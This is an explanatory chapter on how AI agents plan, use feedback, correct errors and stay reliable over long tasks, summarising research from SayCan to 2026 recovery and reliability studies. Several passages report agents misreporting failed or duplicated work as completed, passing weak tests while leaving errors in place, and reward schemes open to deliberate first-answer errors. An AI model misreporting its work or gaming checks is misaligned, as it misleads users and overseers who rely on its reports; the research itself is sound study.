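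Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions, using the language model PaLM. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so most of the drop between kitchens was in movement rather than planning. When the system ignored each skill's chance of success, correct planning in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. When the model wrote free text and a program picked the nearest skill, as in Huang and colleagues' method, correct planning was 74%.

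The second score mattered most for the 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current state, such as what it was already holding. The robot planned 64% of these correctly with the score and 18% without it. The language model caused 65% of all errors, often by ending long tasks early after bringing only one of two objects. The other 35% came from wrong estimates of success. Current robot models work differently, but an agent still has to consider both whether a step would help and whether it can work now.

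### Requests that may already have succeeded

An agent can close a window it opened by mistake or put down a sponge, but a payment or an email is harder to undo, and the agent may not even know whether it went through. Suppose the agent submits the expense claim and gets no reply before the time limit. The network may have lost the request or the reply, or the service may still be processing the claim. If the agent submits the claim again, the researcher may be paid twice, but if it gives up, the researcher may not be paid at all.

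*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and social media posts. The study deliberately caused failures, so its figures show what agents do after a failure, not how often duplicates occur in daily use. The table gives results for the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate (%) |
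|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | No answer | 0.5 |
| The request took effect 90 seconds later | No answer | 56 |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74 |

When a reply was lost, these models nearly always checked the service's records before trying again. This check fails if the original request is still being processed, because the agent finds no record of it and sends a duplicate.

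Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. An agent that always finishes the task within *T* seconds when the network loses its request must resend the request within that time. Suppose the first request was only slow, and took effect after more than *T* + λ seconds, where λ is the delay before new entries appear in the service's records. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and the service acts twice. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

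A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of repeating the operation. When Li added an optional key to every operation that needed one, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the second, for instance by adding "-retry1".

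Harnesses can make this problem worse by repeating failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, this cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the model had no chance to check whether the first request had gone through. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent's final report described the task as completed, so a person reading it would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

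Surprisingly, the strongest models caused fewer duplicates with services whose records they couldn't check (13%) than with services whose records they could (about 30%). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but otherwise trusted what the records showed, which was sometimes out of date.

### Restarting without repeating

A long task also has to survive failures of the agent's software. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. During that time, the computer may well restart.

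Durable execution is a way of programming in which the software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the beginning but skips each completed step and uses the recorded result. The record needs to include the model's replies, because a model that samples a new reply could choose a different supplier halfway through.

For the travel claim, the record at the moment of a crash might be:

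```
1  read the guideline          done      cap: $500 a night
2  attach the hotel receipt    done      hotel.pdf on line 3
3  submit the claim            started   no result
```

On restart, the program skips steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is difficult because the crash may have come before or after the service accepted the claim. *Idempotency and retries*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two settings for such a step. By default, the software runs the step again, which is safe for reading a document but not for charging a card. The other setting turns off automatic retries and reports the step as interrupted. This prevents the step from happening twice, but someone has to check whether it happened.

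If the service accepts idempotency keys, the program can safely repeat the step with the same key. AWS advises creating the key in its own recorded step, so that the restarted program reads the old key from the record. If the program created a new key on every run, the service would treat each repeat as a new request, as with the agents that added "-retry1".

The record shows what was true when each step finished, which may have changed since. In Prakash's example, a supplier raises the price after the agent has placed the order. The manager's approval is still on record, but it was for the old price, so the agent has to ask again.

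## How feedback from the environment changes the plan

Feedback is information about the effects of an action or other changes since the agent made its plan. How much it helps depends on what it contains and whether the model already had that information.

### Kinds of feedback

Suppose the agent in the travel claim has already entered $2,000 for the hotel, the most the guideline allows for four nights. Then the new email arrives with the news that Stanford has paid for one of the nights, so the researcher can now claim only $1,500. Whether the agent corrects the entry depends on what feedback it gets.

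| Content | What the agent reads | What changes in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | "Hotel entry saved" | Nothing, so the agent submits $2,000 |
| Error message | "Line 3: amount too high" | The agent returns to line 3 but still has to find out why |
| Description of the new state | "Inbox: 1 new email" | The agent adds a step to read the email |
| Reason | "Stanford has already paid for one night" | The agent enters $1,500 and checks what else depends on the number of nights |

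The error message would appear only if the expense system had a record of Stanford's payment. The success message is more likely, and it is true because the form did save the entry.

Feedback also differs by source. The notice of a new email comes from the environment, but the researcher could supply the same facts by answering a question from the agent. The model can also criticise its own work, which might reveal a mistake in adding up the receipts but can't reveal Stanford's payment, because nothing in the context window mentions it.

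### Feedback while a robot works

The kitchen robot SayCan estimated from its camera image which skills could succeed, but its language model received no feedback on whether the last skill had succeeded. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text to the prompt after each step, stating whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. In some runs, the model could also ask a person a question.

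In one test, a robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort fruit from bottles. The researchers added random errors to its movements so that it would sometimes fail. The table shows the percentage of successful runs out of ten for each task.

| Feedback after each step | Stacking | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one list of objects at the start) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| List of objects | 40 | 50 | 45 |
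| Success or failure | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Without fresh lists of objects, the plan left out those that had been hidden at the start. The robot also retried failed moves only when it received a success signal.

In 120 kitchen trials, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Telling it whether each skill had succeeded raised this to 48.7%, and also giving it a list of objects raised it to 60.4%. The gain was largest when people deliberately made skills fail. When they did this on tasks that combined driving with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded, while the robot with both kinds of feedback succeeded in 75% of trials. A person wrote the object lists in these trials, so the results show how much accurate descriptions help. A robot that relied on its own vision would probably have done worse.

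The model could also respond when a person changed the goal. In one demonstration, someone gave the robot a new task halfway through and later wrote "finish the previous task", and the model switched correctly both times. Huang and colleagues note that it did not do this consistently. These experiments used language models from 2022 and, like the three methods that follow, are now mainly of historical interest.

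### Explaining why a step failed

A success signal shows that something went wrong, but the agent may need to know why before it can write a better plan. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, gave the model a separate step for this. Their method, DEPS, plays Minecraft as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan as a list of subgoals, with the materials and tools that each one needs.
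2. A separate controller, trained on the game, carries out the subgoals.
3. When a subgoal fails, a program describes the current state in words, including what the agent is carrying.
4. The model compares this description with the subgoal's requirements and explains the failure.
5. The model writes a new plan with the description and the explanation in its prompt.

For example, the agent tries to mine something with a wooden pickaxe and fails. The model infers that the step needs a stone pickaxe, so the new plan includes making one first. When several subgoals could come next, another trained network selects the one it predicts will take the least time, such as cutting the nearest kind of tree.

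Over 71 tasks, each run 30 times, DEPS succeeded 48.6% of the time on average, and 39.4% without the network that selects subgoals. Wang and colleagues' version of Inner Monologue reached 21.6%, but it ran on a different language model. Code as Policies is a fairer comparison because it used the same model as DEPS, and it reached 25.8%. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the explanation from that of the description.

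Replanning raised the success rate on basic tasks, such as making a wooden door, from 28.6% with the original plan to 50.6% with one revision and 79.8% with up to five. On tasks that required iron, the rate was only 2.9% after five revisions and reached 12.6% when the agent could revise until its prompt was full. Most of the remaining failures on hard tasks came from the controller. In a text version of the game that needed no controller, DEPS completed 69.6% of the iron tasks.

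### Lessons from one attempt to the next

Inner Monologue and DEPS use feedback within a single run. Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), lets the agent fail, write down a lesson and start again:

```
τₖ  ~  attempt(g, L)
rₖ  =  evaluate(τₖ)
ℓₖ  =  reflect(τₖ, rₖ, L)
L   ←  latest Ω lessons in L + ℓₖ
```

The agent attempts the goal *g* with its stored lessons *L* in the prompt, and the full record of the run is called the trajectory τ. An evaluator gives the run a score *r*. If the score indicates failure, the model reads the trajectory and writes a lesson ℓ, which the harness adds to the store. The store keeps only the latest Ω lessons, where Ω is between one and three. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a run or the agent runs out of attempts. The model's weights don't change.

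In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to switch on a lamp there. It concluded that it should first find the lamp on desk 1 and then look for the mug. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

With Reflexion, an agent based on ReAct completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld games within 12 consecutive trials. The evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. An agent that retried without writing down lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials.

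The table gives Shinn and colleagues' results with GPT-4 on questions and programming problems, as percentages.

| Test | Source of feedback | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, with search | The correct answers | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| MBPP, Python | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | Tests that the model wrote | 60 | 68 |

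Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on the Rust problems with one part removed at a time. Without the written lessons, accuracy was 60%, the same as without Reflexion. Without the tests, it was 52%, because the model couldn't tell whether its program worked and broke programs that already did.

Developers still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that stores up to three lessons. But Reflexion requires the agent to restart from a clean state, which is easy in a game and often impossible elsewhere. For example, an agent can't keep submitting different versions of an expense claim until the finance office pays one.

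### Criticism without new information

Self-Refine, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), needs no environment at all. A model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, up to four times:

```
fₜ    =  M(x, yₜ)
yₜ₊₁  =  M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)
```

The model that answers the task also writes the feedback on each answer. The feedback prompt asks it to name a specific fault and suggest a remedy, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula.

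Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own output, raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue responses that evaluators preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its mathematics score barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%). ChatGPT gained just as little in mathematics, and its feedback on 94% of its own solutions was "everything looks good". When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

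The dispute over self-correction is mainly about this difference. Revising an answer helps only if the model can detect that the answer needs revising.

### Why some gains disappeared

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined earlier reports that models had improved their reasoning by reviewing it. In some of these experiments, including Reflexion on HotpotQA, the program compared the model's answer with the correct one, accepted it if it was right, and otherwise asked the model to try again. The researchers repeated this procedure, then ran it without the correct answers, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. In the table below, CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

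| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the correct answer | Revised twice without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

A little arithmetic explains the reversal. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and *b* the share of correct answers that it spoils:

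```
stopping at the correct answer:   a + (1 − a)·f
without correct answers:          a + (1 − a)·f − a·b
```

In the first case accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets a chance to change a correct answer. GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers to GSM8K this way. Even if it had fixed as many without help, changing 11% of its correct answers to wrong ones would have cancelled the gain, because it had three times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

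The stopping rule also rewards random guessing. On a question with five options, a program that guesses at random is right 20% of the time. If it can guess again after each wrong answer, without repeating an answer, it will have found the right one 40% of the time after two guesses and 60% after three.

According to Huang and colleagues, self-correction failed because the models could not judge their own reasoning. In CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer pushed it towards a wrong one. Rewording the request changed how much accuracy fell but didn't improve it.

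"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" gives simpler explanations for two apparent successes of self-correction. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, accuracy on GSM8K reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompts made the requirement to use all of them clear only in the feedback. With a clear instruction at the start, the model used 81.8% of the concepts on the first attempt, compared with 67.0% after self-correction in the original study. Self-correction then lowered the new score to 75.1%.

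### Outside checks

The objection applies to a model that reviews its reasoning without new information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, similarly found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, for instance from a program that runs the model's code, a search engine or a proof checker.

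These checks give the agent new facts. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, and the error message often shows where. An agent gets such information from most of its actions, so it is in a better position than a model answering a mathematics question from memory. But the information helps only if it bears on the mistake. Running the code that fills in the expense form shows whether the code works, but not who paid for the hotel.

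Kamoi and colleagues allow an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check one by one. An expense claim partly fits this description. A model asked whether the whole claim is correct may reply that everything looks good, but asking which receipt supports line 3 gives it something definite to compare.

### Training a model to correct itself

Kamoi and colleagues also found that models could learn to correct themselves from large amounts of training data. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct themselves without outside feedback at the time of use. Their method, SCoRe, trains a model to solve a problem in two attempts. Before the second attempt, the model is told that there might be an error, but not whether there is one.

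Simpler training failed in two ways. When the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, it mostly learned to leave its first answer alone. Its own mistakes also changed as training went on, and it got worse at correcting them while getting better at correcting the ones in the examples. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model could earn the full reward either by improving its second attempt or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and it also learned to repeat itself.

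SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, training rewards a correct second attempt but keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can succeed only by revising. In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

```
reward for the second attempt  =  r₂ + α·(r₂ − r₁)
```

Each *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the reward is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a correct one, and −2 for changing a correct one to a wrong one.

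| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH (% of problems) | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 52.6 | 60.0 |
| Correct on the second attempt | 41.4 | 64.4 |
| Wrong, then correct | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Correct, then wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement in self-correction came from reducing how often the model changed correct answers to wrong ones, the weakness that Huang and colleagues had identified. A wrong answer followed by a correct one earns a higher total reward (3) than two correct answers (2), so a model could in principle earn more by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. This model evidently didn't learn to do that, because its accuracy on the first attempt rose.

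Reasoning models probably learn something similar from their ordinary training. A chain of thought that contains a mistake and then a correction still earns the full reward if the final answer is correct. The results from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how well current models check a calculation.

### Whether current agents repair their errors

Two studies from late 2026 tested how agents dealt with errors that had already changed files, accounts or other records. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents and found the action that had caused each failure. They then restored the computer to a point up to 25 steps after that action and let the same agent continue, without telling it that anything was wrong.

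The agents noticed the error in at most 44.0% of cases, and completed at most 25.5% of the tasks in any of three tries. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at noticing errors, but it completed none of the tasks at the point where it noticed the most. GPT-5.5 had the best completion rate. Noticing an error helped surprisingly little. On average, agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed the error and 12.2% of the others. They often identified a problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

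One reason is that the feedback comes late. The error became visible a median of 17 steps after the agent made it, and often only at the end. In one run, Kimi-K3 failed to open a user's order history at step 3, carried on, and wrongly reported success at step 43. The agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots, so by the time an error became visible, its cause might no longer be in the context window.

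The sample contains only failed runs and excludes any error that the agent undid by itself, so these figures do not measure how often agents repair mistakes overall. When starting fresh, GPT-5.5 solved 85.0% of the shorter tasks that Hu and colleagues used to build their workflows.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how much help agents need to recover from errors. Twelve models continued from 129 errors in runs by ten open models, mostly after another model's mistake. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error without causing other damage and finished the task. In conversations with a simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error. The table shows the percentage of runs.

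| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Location of the wrong action | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation and repair plan | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

Telling most models that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference. They needed to know what the action had changed and how to undo it, which fits the idea behind DEPS that knowing why an action failed is more useful than knowing only that it failed. Recovery rates were low partly because 15 of the errors had no possible fix and the researchers knew of none for another 57. For errors with a known fix, the best model still completed only 54% of recoveries with a repair plan, in the two environments that all the models attempted.

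Models seem to recover from failures more often when they control robots than when they carry out software workflows. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), leading models with direct control of robots recovered from 38.9% of the analysed failures within ten actions and from 57.7% by the end of the run. This may be because a dropped object is visible in the next camera image, while a wrong number in a saved form doesn't look wrong. The comparison is rough, because recovering from a failed movement is a smaller task than repairing and finishing a whole workflow.

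Training on recoveries also helps computer-use agents. Hu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 runs that began with an agent's real mistake and ended in success. The trained model detected 35.2% of the errors in its own failed runs, up from 19.9% before training. Training on the same amount of error-free work raised the share only to 23.6%. Neither study included the strongest models now available, which may do better.

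### When feedback misleads

An agent can satisfy a weak success signal without doing the task. This explains why Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP. On that benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Once a wrong program had passed, the agent stopped and submitted it. Tests written by people can have the same weakness. In one of SecondChance's environments, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's official check had left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A developer who used that check as a training reward would reward agents for leaving such errors in place.

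Many failures are silent because the software did exactly what the agent requested. Dokme and colleagues give the example of an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message. To find the mistake, the agent has to compare the line number with the user's request. In a set of runs that the researchers analysed state by state, nine errors were impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them, so even immediate feedback would have come too late and only a check before the action could have helped.

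Success signals can also be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' robot experiments, a false report of failure led to unnecessary repeats, and a false report of success gave the model a mistaken picture of the scene.

Reflexion's lessons on WebShop were so unhelpful that Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials without improvement. A wrong lesson can also carry over to later tasks, as with the taxi receipts, and success can seem to confirm it. Suppose the expense system rejects a claim because its attachments are too large, but reports only "submission failed". The agent concludes that the amount claimed was too high, splits the claim in two and submits both halves. Each half has fewer attachments, so both go through, and the agent stores the lesson that claims for large amounts have to be split.

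## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks, because each step adds another chance of an uncorrected mistake.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task needs *H* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *r*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, then

```
P(success)  =  r × r × … × r  =  r^H
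H(s)        =  ln s / ln r
```

The second line gives the number of steps at which the chance of success has dropped to *s*.

| Per-step reliability *r* | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

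In each row, the agent makes a tenth as many errors per step as in the row above and gets about ten times as far. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that tests of single steps therefore make progress look slower than it is. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on such a test, but it doubles the length of task that an agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, and a further improvement to 99.75% doubles it again.

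Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent catches and fixes a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective reliability is

```
r′  =  1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)
```

With *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, so the task length that the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693 with no change to the model. The calculation assumes that repairs are complete and require no extra work, but the computer-use agents in the recovery tests often noticed an error and did not repair the damage.

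### Where the formula breaks down

The steps of a real task depend on one another. If the agent misreads the hotel cap in the travel claim, the hotel entry and the total will both be wrong, although the agent made only one mistake. Many mistakes are harmless. Opening the wrong email adds only one extra call, and if a form rejects an empty field, the agent has to fill it in.

Average reliability can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has *r* = 0.9 on the other half. Its average reliability is 0.95, which by the formula gives 36% success over 20 steps. The actual rate is 56%, and it stays above 50% however long the tasks get. Success on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can therefore decline much more slowly than the average reliability suggests. It can also decline faster if the agent becomes less reliable as a run goes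 on.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant. To keep planning and knowledge out of the experiment, they put a dictionary in the prompt that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

The models in the main experiment had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant *r* can't explain.

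Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, so the length of the context had hardly affected them. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones these models made.

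Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the same manner, so a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Their chains of thought didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns from the context may have helped. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier history helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully remove the effect of earlier errors.

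Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many numbers reasoning models could add with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the compounding formula to these results.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied reliability per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
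| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

All four models, which date from 2025, made fewer than two errors per thousand additions, yet the best got 18 times as far as the worst. Their successors can probably go further. The task is also much simpler than an agent's work, because the model never has to choose an action and can regroup the additions to shorten the calculation. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

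### Step count or context length

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how success varied with the number of steps in 10,664 runs by nine models. In three kinds of task, the model followed a series of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, an agent followed a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. The table shows ToolQA success rates in percent for four of the models, along with the rates given by the compounding formula when it is fitted to DeepSeek-V3's result at eight steps.

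| | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 27 |
| Formula with *r* = 0.951 | 90 | 82 | 67 | 45 |

DeepSeek-V3 did better than the formula predicted on short chains and worse on long ones. Across all four kinds of task, the formula fit the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal found that reliability fell within long runs, from 58% of steps correct in the first third to 44% in the last, and that agents rarely recovered once they had made an error.

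Mittal then tested whether the number of steps or the length of the context caused the decline. In one version of the instruction tasks, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In another, it kept only a short record of the current state and the latest turns, and in a third it received all the instructions in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36% with the full history, 50% with the shortened history and 33% with the single prompt. The model started from a lower success rate with the single prompt, but its rate of decline did not differ significantly from that with the full history.

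Mittal concludes that the number of steps is responsible and that developers who shorten the context to save money may make their agents worse. The experiment supports the second conclusion better than the first. Shortening the history also removed the agent's earlier work, as compaction can, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. A series of at most 32 short instructions is also probably too short to cause context rot. Shortening the context helped in the much longer web searches that Xia and colleagues studied.

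The models are mostly small or old, and a current agent would do far better at following sixteen links. Mittal's projections also don't follow from its average per-step reliability of 0.61. It projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. No single value of *r* fits both projections, since 42% at eight steps requires 0.90 and 24% at a hundred requires 0.986. Perhaps Mittal averaged separate projections for each model and task, which would produce this slow decline. Either way, the projections are not a sound estimate of how agents perform in practice.

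### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks into the smallest possible steps and solved it, even though each extra step adds risk. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would on average fail after about a hundred.

The MAKER system makes a separate model call for every move and includes only the information needed for that move. The context therefore never grows, and the model has no record of earlier mistakes to imitate. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, because they are more likely to contain a wrong move.

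For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, then

```
P(right move wins)  =  p^k / ( p^k + (1 − p)^k )
```

The worst case is when all the wrong votes agree, since wrong votes split among different answers are easier to outvote. The table shows this case for *p* = 0.99.

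| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four takes about four calls per move on average, or a little over four million calls for the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough for this.

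Voting at each step works so well because it corrects each mistake before the next step builds on it. When Sinha and colleagues instead took a majority vote over several finished answers, the models could add up only slightly longer lists. If each attempt has hundreds of chances to go wrong, too few attempts reach the right answer for it to win the vote.

The method requires that someone define the steps in advance and that the right answer to each step be the most likely one. The puzzle meets both conditions unusually well. The travel claim does not meet the first, because the new email changes which steps are needed. If most of the votes share a mistake, requiring a larger lead makes the method more certain to choose the wrong answer.

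### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 80% can describe two very different agents. One completes eight out of ten tasks every time and always fails the other two. The other completes each task on 80% of its attempts. Two measures distinguish them. For a task that the agent completes with probability *p*, they are

```
pass@k  =  1 − (1 − p)^k        at least one success in k attempts
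pass^k  =  p^k                  success in all k attempts
```

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 8 tasks of 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Completes every task 80% of the time | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

If a programmer can run the agent five times and pick a version that passes the tests, the second agent is better. If the agent files one expense claim a week without anyone checking, the first is better, because people can learn which claims it gets wrong and file those themselves.

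Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied such differences in 15 models released over 24 months. They tested the models on the GAIA benchmark, a set of questions for a general assistant with tools, and on the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers. Their twelve measures fall into four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did |
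|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran the same task several times and compared outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Added tool failures, changed data formats or reworded the request, and compared accuracy with normal runs |
| Predictability | Compared the agent's stated confidence with whether it succeeded |
| Safety | Counted broken rules, such as unauthorised actions, and rated the harm |

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. This is 1 for a task that the agent always completes or always fails, 0.36 for one it completes 80% of the time, and 0 for one it completes half the time. An agent that fails everything would be perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They keep safety separate because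 an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. According to *Key Findings*, a summary by the same team, reliability improved moderately in the structured customer-service tasks and hardly at all in the open-ended ones. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which have more ways to solve a problem.

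The agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded a request. Their stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but it didn't consistently become more useful for predicting which tasks they would fail. The improvement is therefore less helpful than it looks to a user deciding which of ten claims to check. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations.

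Part of the slow progress comes from how Rabanser and colleagues calculated the overall score. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool failures, so that part of the score had little room to rise. This limit doesn't affect the study's low scores for repeated success or its finding that confidence is a poor guide to individual failures. The study also predates the strongest current models.

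### Sessions without a reset

Most benchmarks give the agent a clean environment for every task, but in real use an agent often starts with the files, notes and mistakes left over from earlier tasks. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a study in which Froger and colleagues turned the benchmarks GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro into sequences of tasks with no reset in between. Agents became less reliable as history and earlier errors accumulated. Froger and colleagues then trained agents with reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so that the agents could learn how their actions affect later tasks. This made them more reliable, including on kinds of task that weren't in the training. Voss gives no figures for either effect, so the size of each is hard to judge.

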